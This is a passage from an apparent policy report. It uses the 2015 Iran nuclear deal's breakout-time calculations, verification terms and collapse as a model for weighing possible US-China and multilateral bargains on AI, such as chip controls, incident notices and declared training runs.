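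The reactor Iran was building at Arak offered a second route to a bomb, through plutonium. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, wrote in The Forward's *Negotiator Breaks Down Science of Iran Nuclear Deal* that the original design could have made enough for one or two weapons a year. The parties specified a new design in the deal's annex, down to the width of the fuel pellets. The redesigned reactor would produce about 850 grams of plutonium-239 in a cycle of some 250 days, mixed with other types of plutonium that make it poor bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a weapon, so Iran would have to run the reactor for at least five years to collect that much. Iran also agreed to send the used fuel abroad.

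Inspectors could visit Natanz daily. At a suspicious undeclared site, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on the terms of access. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the parties had 7 days to decide, by five votes out of eight, and Iran had 3 more days to comply. The United States, the three European states and the EU held five of the votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an inspection.

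The powers lifted some sanctions at the start and promised to lift the rest after eight and ten years. They also wanted to be able to bring UN sanctions back, but Russia or China could normally veto such a move, so the drafters created what diplomats called the snapback. If a party complained to the Security Council of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

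### Breakout time, step by step

*Breakout time* is the time a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. It leaves out the time needed to build the weapon.

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gave the basic figures in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from the last months of the talks. Material for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU if Iran starts from natural uranium. An IR-1, its first-generation centrifuge, does between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. So

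breakout time in years = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year).

Iran had about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges running. At 1 SWU each per year, they would need 5,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.56 years, or between six and seven months, to produce 5,000 SWU. The 5,060 machines in the final deal would need just under twelve months.

But Iran didn't have to start from natural uranium, and most of the work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post of deliberately crude calculations, splits the job in two. Each kilogram of 3.67 per cent uranium takes 4.7 SWU to make. Turning 1,000 kg of it into 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes another 1,000 SWU. The whole job therefore comes to

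1,000 × 4.7 + 1,000 = 5,700 SWU,

which is more than Heinonen's figure because this method leaves more uranium-235 in the waste. A state that already holds the 1,000 kg has only the last 1,000 SWU to do. Iran held over seven tonnes. On paper its 9,000 running machines could have finished in six weeks. The US government's estimate was two to three months, even with every installed centrifuge in use, partly because Iran's machines performed well below their theoretical capacity.

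Under the deal Iran could keep 300 kg. It would have to make the missing 700 kg, which takes 700 × 4.7 = 3,290 SWU, and then do the last 1,000 SWU of work. 5,060 machines would need about ten months to do the total of 4,290 SWU. The cap applies to uranium hexafluoride gas, which is one-third fluorine by weight, and correcting for this adds another month. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran would also install about 340 more centrifuges every month, and gets nine months plus the time needed to rearrange the pipes. These results are close to the official figure of a year, though a determined critic could reduce it by months by changing an assumption.

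The same sum shows how negotiators could trade centrifuges for uranium. If *S* is the stockpile in kilograms (up to 1,000) and *T* the breakout time in years, the number of IR-1s Iran can keep is

*N* = (1,000 + 4.7 × (1,000 − *S*)) ÷ *T*.

With *T* fixed at the ten months just calculated, the options look like this:

| Stockpile at 3.67% | Work remaining | Centrifuges allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5,700 SWU | about 6,700 |
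| 300 kg | 4,290 SWU | 5,060 |
| 600 kg | 2,880 SWU | about 3,400 |
| 1,000 kg | 1,000 SWU | about 1,200 |

For every extra 100 kg of uranium Iran keeps, it must give up about 550 centrifuges. Each row gives Washington the same warning, so it should have had no preference among them, but Tehran preferred to keep centrifuges. Its leaders had presented them to the public as a national achievement, and probably few Iranians cared how much gas was in storage. So Iran gave up nearly all of its stockpile and kept more centrifuges than it otherwise could have. The formula also shows why the deal had to specify the type of centrifuge. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts the newer IR-2m at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so between 1,000 and 1,700 of them could replace all 5,060 IR-1s.

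### Physicists in the talks

Moniz had spent forty years on the physics faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, had earned his doctorate in nuclear engineering in the 1970s. Both joined the talks in February 2015, when the diplomats were struggling with the technical questions. Together they worked through the number of centrifuges, research on newer models and the Arak design. They could follow each other's calculations, and each held high enough office to tell his own government what it could safely accept. Neither delegation therefore had the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in the AI talks.

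The US national laboratories, which design and maintain American nuclear weapons and employ many of the country's enrichment experts, supported Moniz. Hinderstein writes that the important modelling of possible terms happens there rather than at the negotiating table. For example, a proposal to let Iran keep more machines, or to store the surplus ones instead of destroying them, required a new breakout calculation. The laboratories also knew how inspections worked. Los Alamos has trained every IAEA inspector since 1980, according to Moniz, and American laboratories developed many of the seals and monitoring devices that inspectors use.

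Hinderstein advises negotiators in later talks to bring technical experts into the room and listen to them, especially when the chief negotiator is not a famous physicist. She warns that the Iranians will bring a full team of their own.

### Partial steps and postponed details

American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman. In November 2013, Iran and the six powers signed an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, before negotiating the final deal. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and got rid of its stock of 20 per cent gas in return for limited sanctions relief. These steps alone lengthened breakout time from one or two months to two or three, according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center.

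The interim text also outlined the final deal. Its preamble, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *APPENDIX C*, promised Iran "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits". Iran therefore knew before its first concession that it would keep some centrifuges. Heinonen complained, however, that no IAEA report had shown Iran's stock of low-enriched gas below 7.5 tonnes, where it should have stayed. Still, Hinderstein credits the interim stage with building enough trust for the larger bargain, and thinks small, partly reversible steps are even more necessary in talks where the parties trust each other less.

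The final deal had stages too, and Iran went first. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA had certified by 16 January 2016 that Iran had disposed of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and the core of the Arak reactor. The main sanctions relief began only after that certification.

Some details were still open when the parties signed. Iran wanted to make reactor fuel at home without counting it towards the 300 kg cap, and the United States feared that Iran could turn the fuel back into gas. Whether it could depends on the fuel's chemistry, which specialists had not finished discussing. Paragraph 59 of Annex I gave a technical working group a year to draw up criteria. Hinderstein reports that the United States had a veto in those discussions. Iranian-made fuel also counted against the cap until the group approved an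 exemption, which made it much less risky for the United States to postpone the question, since only Iran would lose from a delay.

In Hinderstein's view, an agreement comes when all sides believe they have won. Settling on 5,060 centrifuges made this possible. President Hassan Rouhani could truthfully tell Iranians that the world had accepted their enrichment programme, and Moniz could truthfully tell Americans that Iran was giving up well over two thirds of its machines.

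### What the critics said

Many critics thought breakout time measured the wrong danger, because a state that wants a bomb is unlikely to race for it at a plant under inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* acknowledges that US intelligence agencies expected Iran to use secret sites. Heinonen estimated that the IAEA would notice an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran concealed its work, laboratory analysis of dust samples and the follow-up could take three months or more.

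Supporters replied that a secret plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and that the deal covered the whole supply chain. Inspectors would follow uranium ore for 25 years and the main centrifuge parts for 20, so Iran would have to hide a mine or a factory as well as the plant. Moniz added that nuclear material leaves traces that nobody can remove in 24 days. This argument is good for enrichment but weaker for weapon design. Perkovich and colleagues warned that Iran might well remove evidence of explosives testing within that time. Section T of the annex banned such work, but Levite (2021) points out in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* that the parties never put the section into practice.

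The expiry dates were harder to defend. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* started from the official breakout time of one year and calculated that Iran could break out in four weeks with 13 times the enrichment capacity. That would take about 66,000 IR-1 centrifuges, or 13,000 to 22,000 of the newer models. The Belfer guide records a disagreement among its contributors over whether breakout time in year 15 would be two to three months, as before the deal, or a few weeks. Moniz replied that the ban on nuclear weapons and the basic transparency duties were permanent. The guide gives a stronger answer, which is that Iran could have reached the same point much sooner without a deal.

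The deal also left out Iran's missiles and the armed groups Iran supports abroad. Alistair Burt, a British minister, recalled in The National that he was present when US secretary of state Rex Tillerson raised this at the United Nations. Iranian foreign minister Javad Zarif answered that a deal covering everything would never have been reached. Burt agreed that the omission was a weakness but thought the nuclear limits were worth having anyway.

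### From withdrawal to war

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, citing the missiles and the armed groups, and reimposed American sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By early 2021 its breakout time had fallen to about three months, according to Levite, and that spring it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. President Biden tried to revive the deal and failed.

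Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran shut the inspectors out of them. Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback, and UN sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and a wider war began.

Iran and the United States tried the interim-then-final sequence again in a memorandum signed on 17 June 2026. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that Iran agreed at least to dilute its enriched stockpile under IAEA supervision, that the United States promised to end all sanctions, and that the two countries left enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days. In 2013 inspectors had been working in Iran throughout, but this time they had no access to the bombed sites. Fighting resumed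 within about two weeks. The deadline passed on 17 August without a deal, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

In November the IAEA still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported.

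Returning to the 2015 terms would no longer keep Iran's breakout time at a year. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran can now install six groups of centrifuges a month instead of two, and that each machine does about 6 SWU a year. On those assumptions, breakout would take four to five months under the old caps. Even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months if it could still build machines at that pace. Nobody outside Iran knows whether it can after the bombing.

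### Design and politics

The nuclear limits worked while the parties kept them. In *Key JCPOA Negotiator Talks Prospects for New Deal*, Moniz told Chaffee that the caps of 300 kg on Iran's enriched uranium stockpile and 3.67 per cent on its enrichment level would have run until early 2031, so Iran could not have built up its stockpile of 60 per cent enriched uranium under the deal. The American decision to leave, rather than an Iranian rush to build a bomb, began the deal's breakdown.

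Support in Washington had been weak from the start. In September 2015, 58 of 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 needed. President Obama had not submitted the deal as a treaty, which would have required 67 votes in favour, so his successor could withdraw without asking Congress.

Some of the deal's faults were in its design. Section T had no working procedure for checking compliance, and the cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026 even if every party had stayed in the deal. The protection against cheating was also unequal, because the powers could bring back sanctions if Iran violated the deal, but if the United States violated it, Iran could only stop complying. European governments wanted to keep trading, but their companies would not risk American penalties, so Iran lost much of what it had bargained for.

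Leaving out missiles made the 2015 deal possible, but it also gave Trump a reason to abandon the deal in 2018. A broader package might have won more support in Washington, but if Zarif was right, Iran would not have signed it.

The withdrawal has also made Iran less willing to act first. In 2015 it dismantled most of its centrifuges before the main sanctions relief arrived. In December 2026, *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026) reported that Iran wanted sanctions lifted and the American naval blockade ended before its officials would meet the Americans, and that Washington refused to make concessions in exchange for a meeting.

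## What each state wants on AI, and which packages could meet it

When Iran and the six powers signed their interim agreement in 2013, each side knew roughly what the other wanted. Governments have said much less about what they want from an agreement on AI. Most of the evidence of their aims comes from press conferences, official summaries and the subjects that delegations decline to discuss.

### The United States: its lead, misuse and distillation

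The Trump administration wants above all to stay ahead. After the September 2026 summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a leader doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year to eighteen months. Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* had put it at eight months. How much Washington thinks it can safely concede depends a good deal on which estimate it believes.

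Washington also worries about what criminals and terrorists could do with the strongest models. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls Bessent's warning about large-scale AI attacks on American banks and expects Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. A model built in either country could then harm both. McGuire opposes most deals with Beijing, but he agrees that a non-state group with an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries.

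The third American complaint is distillation. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Chinese companies would lose a cheap way of keeping up if they stopped, so Beijing is unlikely to promise this without getting something in return.

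### China: chips, rank and suspicion

China's oldest demand is an end to the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines that Washington introduced in October 2022. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question is what safety cooperation would look like if the United States also denies China the computing power to work at the frontier.

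Beijing also wants Washington to treat it as an equal. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" first among the results of the September summit, and the AI dialogue seventh. At the White House, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. China will therefore probably refuse any disclosure duty or restraint that the United States does not also accept.

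Chinese officials and commentators also suspect that limits on AI are a trap. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in September calling for a global slowdown in AI, the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to keep the chip controls so that America would stay ahead. McGuire traces the attitude to Chinese military strategists who argue that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages and that Soviet concessions hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

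But China also has safety worries. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab has begun testing models for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's. A Chinese delegation may therefore want something from safety talks for China's own benefit, though this was hard to see in Geneva.

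### Middle powers and developing states

Britain, France, Canada and similar countries rely heavily on models that foreign companies built. They want a say in the rules, and they want someone other than the developer to test the models. Some of them can also obstruct a deal. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, which puts the Netherlands in the position of state C in the invented example. A bill before the US Senate, the Match Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to follow American restrictions more closely, and their companies would lose sales because of a policy made in Washington.

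Most developing states worry more about being left out of the AI race than about the race itself. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping them build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see the organisation as a way for Beijing to set the rules. They may be right, but a government with few chips and engineers will still compare the organisation with whatever Washington offers.

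### A nuclear model for matching measures to concerns

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) addresses a similar problem, in which the United States, Russia and China all said they supported arms control but feared different things. It makes nine proposals, six for political commitments and three for treaties, and considers whose worry each would relieve, how the parties could check it and whether anyone would need to be paid.

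Russia fears that American interceptors in Europe could stop its long-range missiles. Acton and colleagues suggest that Washington invite Russia to watch two test flights near Hawaii and measure the interceptors' top speed with its own instruments. China worries about missile defences in space, while the United States worries that China will build enough warheads to match the American total. A joint halt to making nuclear bomb material would favour the United States, which has a surplus, so Acton and colleagues suggest pairing it with an American promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space. Advance notice of missile tests and space launches benefits all three countries, so none of them needs a concession in return.

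It helps to separate the measures that every party wants from those that only one party wants. Governments can agree on the first kind at once, but they have to combine the second kind with something the other parties want. The paper acknowledges that this matching does not create the political will to sign, but it does show where a party would be giving something up without getting something in return. The table below applies the same exercise to AI.

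| Who is concerned | Concern | Possible measure | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Losing its lead | Agreements that leave chip sales and development alone | China, which gets no relief |
| United States | Cyber and biological misuse | Incident notices, shared testing methods | Developers, who must report failures |
| United States | Distillation | A ban on mass copying of a model's outputs | Chinese developers |
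| China | Chip controls | A freeze on new controls, or licensed access to chips | The United States, which risks some of its lead |
| China | Equal status | The same duties for both countries | American developers, who must disclose as much as Chinese ones |
| China | Limits as a trap | Short terms, review dates, a right to leave | The United States, which gets a weaker commitment |
| Middle powers | A voice, outside testing | Seats in the talks, independent evaluators | Developers, and the two leading states, which lose some control of the agenda |
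| Developing states | Access to AI and its benefits | Cheap computing power, training, open models | Richer governments and AI companies |

The United States and China would make the concessions in most of the table's rows that matter to other states. The largest concession either could make to the other is an easing of US export controls on chips.

### Chip controls leave the agenda

On 25 September 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, told CNBC that the United States had taken export controls "that are national security issues" off the table in that week's trade talks. He had attended the AI session in New York five days earlier and said nobody raised the controls there, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* also reports Greer saying they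 were not on the agenda. In May he had said much the same about the Beijing summit, according to Hunnicutt (2026) for Reuters.

China did not insist. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Beijing has grown more confident about making its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Beijing even resisted American offers of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip before letting a few companies buy limited numbers.

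But Chinese developers still need foreign computing power. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much computing power as American firms in 2026. Many Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia instead. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

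On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved against these rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. That is the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Ten thousand advanced chips would take some 104 days over a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so 750 of them would take

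104 × 10,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 1,390 days,

or nearly four years. A Chinese company that stays under the limit therefore can't rent its way to a frontier model at one data centre, or at several linked ones. The department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia and scheduled it to take effect on the day he met Xi.

The Americans set chips aside, which kept the AI dialogue from turning into the argument that had dominated the Geneva talks. But this also removed the main concession they could offer. In the hypothetical example, B gives notice only because A loosens its chip controls. Without that trade, the two governments can agree only on measures that both want anyway, as they have in all their agreements on AI so far.

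Chips are still part of the trade talks. In October 2025, at Busan in South Korea, the United States and China paused new tariffs and export controls. Technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo told the South China Morning Post, in an article carried by The Korea Times, that Chinese officials see any new American control as a breach of that truce and would respond by restricting rare earths, which many electronics manufacturers need. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If Washington is already holding back on chip controls in exchange for rare earths, it can't easily offer the same restraint in exchange for training declarations.

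An offer of chips would also be harder to believe now. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Trump has less room to deliver what he promises. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) lists Senate proposals for tighter controls, including one to let Congress review chip licences. Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, so Beijing may see little reason to make concessions for them.

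### Incident notice and work against non-state groups

Both governments would gain from warning each other about dangerous AI incidents and working together against criminals and terrorists. Bessent said the United States had proposed a channel for incident warnings, and China agreed to it without visibly getting anything in return. Singer suggests that they also discuss how to test models for extreme risks, for example how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave. The two sides would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

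*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also proposes a modest exchange of technical practices, which would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Leaving out open-source policy makes the talks easier but much less useful. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies after a warning. Testing models before publication would probably do more to prevent terrorist use than a hotline would. China would bear most of the burden, since Xi has promoted the country as a pioneer of open-source AI.

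Developers would lose some privacy about their failures, and a notice might tell the other government which systems are vulnerable. The package also leaves out attacks by governments, because neither country will report its own spies. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty targets.

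The checks can be light because neither country disarms on the basis of the notices, so a missing one does limited harm. Each government can compare the notices it receives with the attacks it sees on its own networks, and receiving no notice after a known incident would show that the channel is failing.

### Human control and nuclear risk

Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other keeps to the Biden-Xi statement of 2024 or the Shenzhen understanding. Adding nuclear measures that each side can observe would help, and launch notification is a good candidate. In 2021, Acton and colleagues found that Russia had notification agreements with both countries, but the United States and China had none with each other. If an AI warning system mistook a Chinese missile test for an attack, an American officer who had received notice of the test would have a reason to doubt the warning.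 Satellites can detect a launch, so each side would soon know if the other stopped giving notice.

Every country gains from a lower risk of accidental nuclear war, but commanders give up some speed. China would also have to acknowledge that transparency between rivals can be useful, which it had not done by 2021. Some officials in all three countries may fear that advance notice helps foreign spies aim their sensors, though Acton and colleagues think it would add little to what those spies can already collect. In September, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and that memorandum could provide a channel for the notices.

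McGuire doubts that agreement on human control can extend much beyond nuclear weapons. He says these are probably "a class of one", because each military wants the advantages of AI in every other area. The later Shenzhen understanding sounds broader, but it is so vague that it may not require either military to change anything.

### Declared training runs in return for chips

This package is closest to the invented example. The United States would learn of large Chinese training runs before they produced a dangerous model, Chinese developers would get more computing power, and Nvidia would regain customers. Huawei and Cambricon, the leading Chinese chip suppliers, would lose some of the home market that the controls have helped them win.

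Washington's main fear is that China will catch up. Singer rejects any trade of "chips for safety", and McGuire says such a trade would leave the United States hoping that China complied and didn't turn its new power against American security. The United States also could not take back delivered chips if China stopped its declarations, which it could do at any time.

Two versions would reduce that risk. Washington could offer only a freeze on new controls, which Triolo thinks Beijing was already seeking in September. Or it could let Chinese companies rent chips instead of buying them, which would give China something it wants while letting the United States cut off access. Under the November rule, exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and their owners. The Commerce Department could license a data centre to serve a Chinese company if the company declared every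 run above a compute threshold, and withdraw the licence if the declarations stopped.

Rental would provide no information about runs on Chinese-made or smuggled chips. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars them from buying. Beijing might also dislike having its best developers depend on machines that Washington can turn off. If Beijing insists on equal duties, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare their runs too, which would conflict with Trump's refusal to be more open.

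Negotiators would have to check that the declarations are complete and that the chips stay where they should. Partial checks may be enough. Acton and colleagues judged that Chinese and American stockpiles of bomb material could not be fully checked, and concluded that each government would have to decide whether it was better off with unverified figures than with none. Unverified figures on training runs would also be worth having if the United States gave something it could take back in exchange.

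### Restraint in return for shared benefits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In a similar agreement on AI, most countries would agree not to build or host the most dangerous systems, and the countries leading in AI would supply them with safe models, computing power and training.

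Developing states would gain access, and the leaders would face fewer rivals and fewer places where dangerous work could go undetected. Countries with their own ambitions, such as France and India, would give up the most. Inspectors would have to look for large undeclared data centres. Somebody would also have to check that the leaders delivered the benefits and kept their own promises of restraint. The nuclear precedent for this is poor, because the nuclear powers' pledge to disarm had no deadline and non-nuclear states have complained about the result for decades.

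Dodge and Hochberg object that sharing spreads the danger. They point to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of 1953, which let some technology and trained staff pass into weapons programmes. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only one reason for that, but nuclear weapons have spread less than these examples suggest.

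A government that can download a capable Chinese model free of charge will not give up much for access to another one. The leading AI states would have to offer something scarcer, such as computing power. At present Washington is asking for restraint and offering nothing in return. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it threatens measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

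The United States and China would also have to agree on their obligations to each other. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would expect the same status in an AI agreement. The United States would then have to promise restraint alongside China, but Trump has ruled out slowing AI development.

### Three proposals for a wider group

In November 2026 Britain, France and the UN secretary-general each promoted an arrangement that is not limited to Washington and Beijing.

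Britain's package would involve the fewest governments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It offers middle powers a voice in a group that includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The burden would fall on developers, through disclosure and outside checks. The American and Chinese leaders have already said that humans should stay in control, so they should find that principle easy to accept.

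Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies have already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Governments without frontier developers get a first claim to such testing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft get credit for signing a text that sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

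UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework would offer the most to developing states, many of which are outside the other two groups. The leading states would have to accept scrutiny from a body in which they might be heavily outnumbered. None of the three proposals, as their sponsors have described them, would ease chip restrictions on China or protect the American lead. They could widen a bargain between the two countries but are unlikely to replace it.

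### The case against bargaining

McGuire, who handled arms control with Russia at the State Department before he led US-China AI policy under Biden, thinks Beijing will not bargain in good faith while it believes it can catch up. He says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He also argues that its leaders never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which was followed within nine months by the first US-Soviet hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. He recommends "maximum pressure". He estimates that closing the loopholes in US export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, and that a frightened China would then accept and keep an agreement.

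Some of this has held up, since China has not accepted any costly limit on its AI. But it agreed to the incident channel in September without visibly demanding chips, which is not what McGuire's account of its motives would suggest. Chan's evidence also suggests that the controls helped push China towards making its own chips, and each Chinese chip that replaces an American one weakens American leverage. McGuire expects China to negotiate in return for modest limits on American AI, but a United States two years ahead would have less reason than ever to offer them.

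The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes AI talks with China but warns against signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* bases this advice on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, after the other powers had spent a decade planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that an AI treaty could fail in either way, because nobody can measure AI as they can a ship's tonnage.

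Neither treaty harmed the United States as much as this implies. Japan had to give two years' notice before withdrawing, and the US Navy had not yet built all the ships it was allowed; Congress authorised the rest only in 1934. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the United States did not abandon a programme it wanted to keep. The convention also had no inspections, which is a strong reason to refuse limits on AI development without good checks. It is only a weak reason to refuse a launch notice or an incident report, since these bring some benefit even if the other side is unreliable.

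Dodge and Hochberg think arms control misunderstands what AI is. Treaties count weapons and cap them, but one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. They call it a "category error" to treat such a thing as a weapon, and say that neither chips, models nor engineers lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. They would have the United States deny China chips, machines and expertise. (By the article's own note, Claude largely wrote the section that contains this argument.)

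They are right that an inspector learns little about how chips are used by counting them. But their own policy requires governments to know where the chips are and who is using them. The November rule even limits how much processing performance a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. If American officials can enforce that limit, they can probably also check part of a declaration. If they can't, export controls will leak as badly as a treaty would, and the article gives several examples of leaks. The objection also doesn't apply to incident or launch notices, which don't involve counting AI.

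A government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage may see no reason to bargain, because no package could be worth as much to it as winning without a deal. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent has warned that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins.

The argument depends on leaving out the chance that the race ends badly for both. Suppose that winning is worth +10 to the leader, losing −10 and a disaster −100. If *q* is the probability of disaster and *p* the leader's probability of winning otherwise, racing is worth

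(1 − *q*)(10*p* − 10(1 − *p*)) − 100*q*.

With *p* at 0.8, the expected value of racing is 6 − 106*q*. An agreement worth +1 that removed the risk of disaster would be better than racing if *q* were above about 5 per cent. If the leader were certain of winning, the threshold would be about 8 per cent. A real agreement would remove only part of the risk. If it halved *q*, a leader with *p* at 0.8 should prefer the agreement only if the leader estimated the risk of disaster from racing at more than about 9 per cent. These values are invented, but they show that in a case like this the leader's fear of disaster can matter more than its confidence of winning.

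Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a policy memo in which Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Bessent, too, thinks the United States has to be ahead to engage meaningfully on safety. If they are right, Washington can bargain best while it leads. Bessent complains that Chinese companies are closing the gap by distillation, which is a reason for him to seek terms sooner.

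## Building a technical team that both sides believe

Trump puts the American lead in AI at a year to eighteen months, and McGuire put it at eight months. A Chinese delegation will have its own estimate and little reason to accept either figure. Yet both governments need such estimates to work out what a package is worth to them. *Technical credibility* is how far other parties believe a delegation's or an expert's claims about capabilities, implementation and checks. It has at least five parts, and a sceptical counterpart can test each one.

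| Part | What the other side can test | How a delegation loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims about capabilities | Whether its own experts get the same result | A prominent claim turns out to be false |
| Practical experience | Whether the experts have run or inspected such systems | A rule they drafted proves unworkable on site |
| Openness about uncertainty | Whether they give error ranges and admit what they can't detect | Someone reveals doubts they had hidden |
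| Independence | Who pays them, and whether they ever contradict their sponsor | All their findings suit the sponsor |
| Authority | Whether their government has kept the promises they made | Their capital overrules them |

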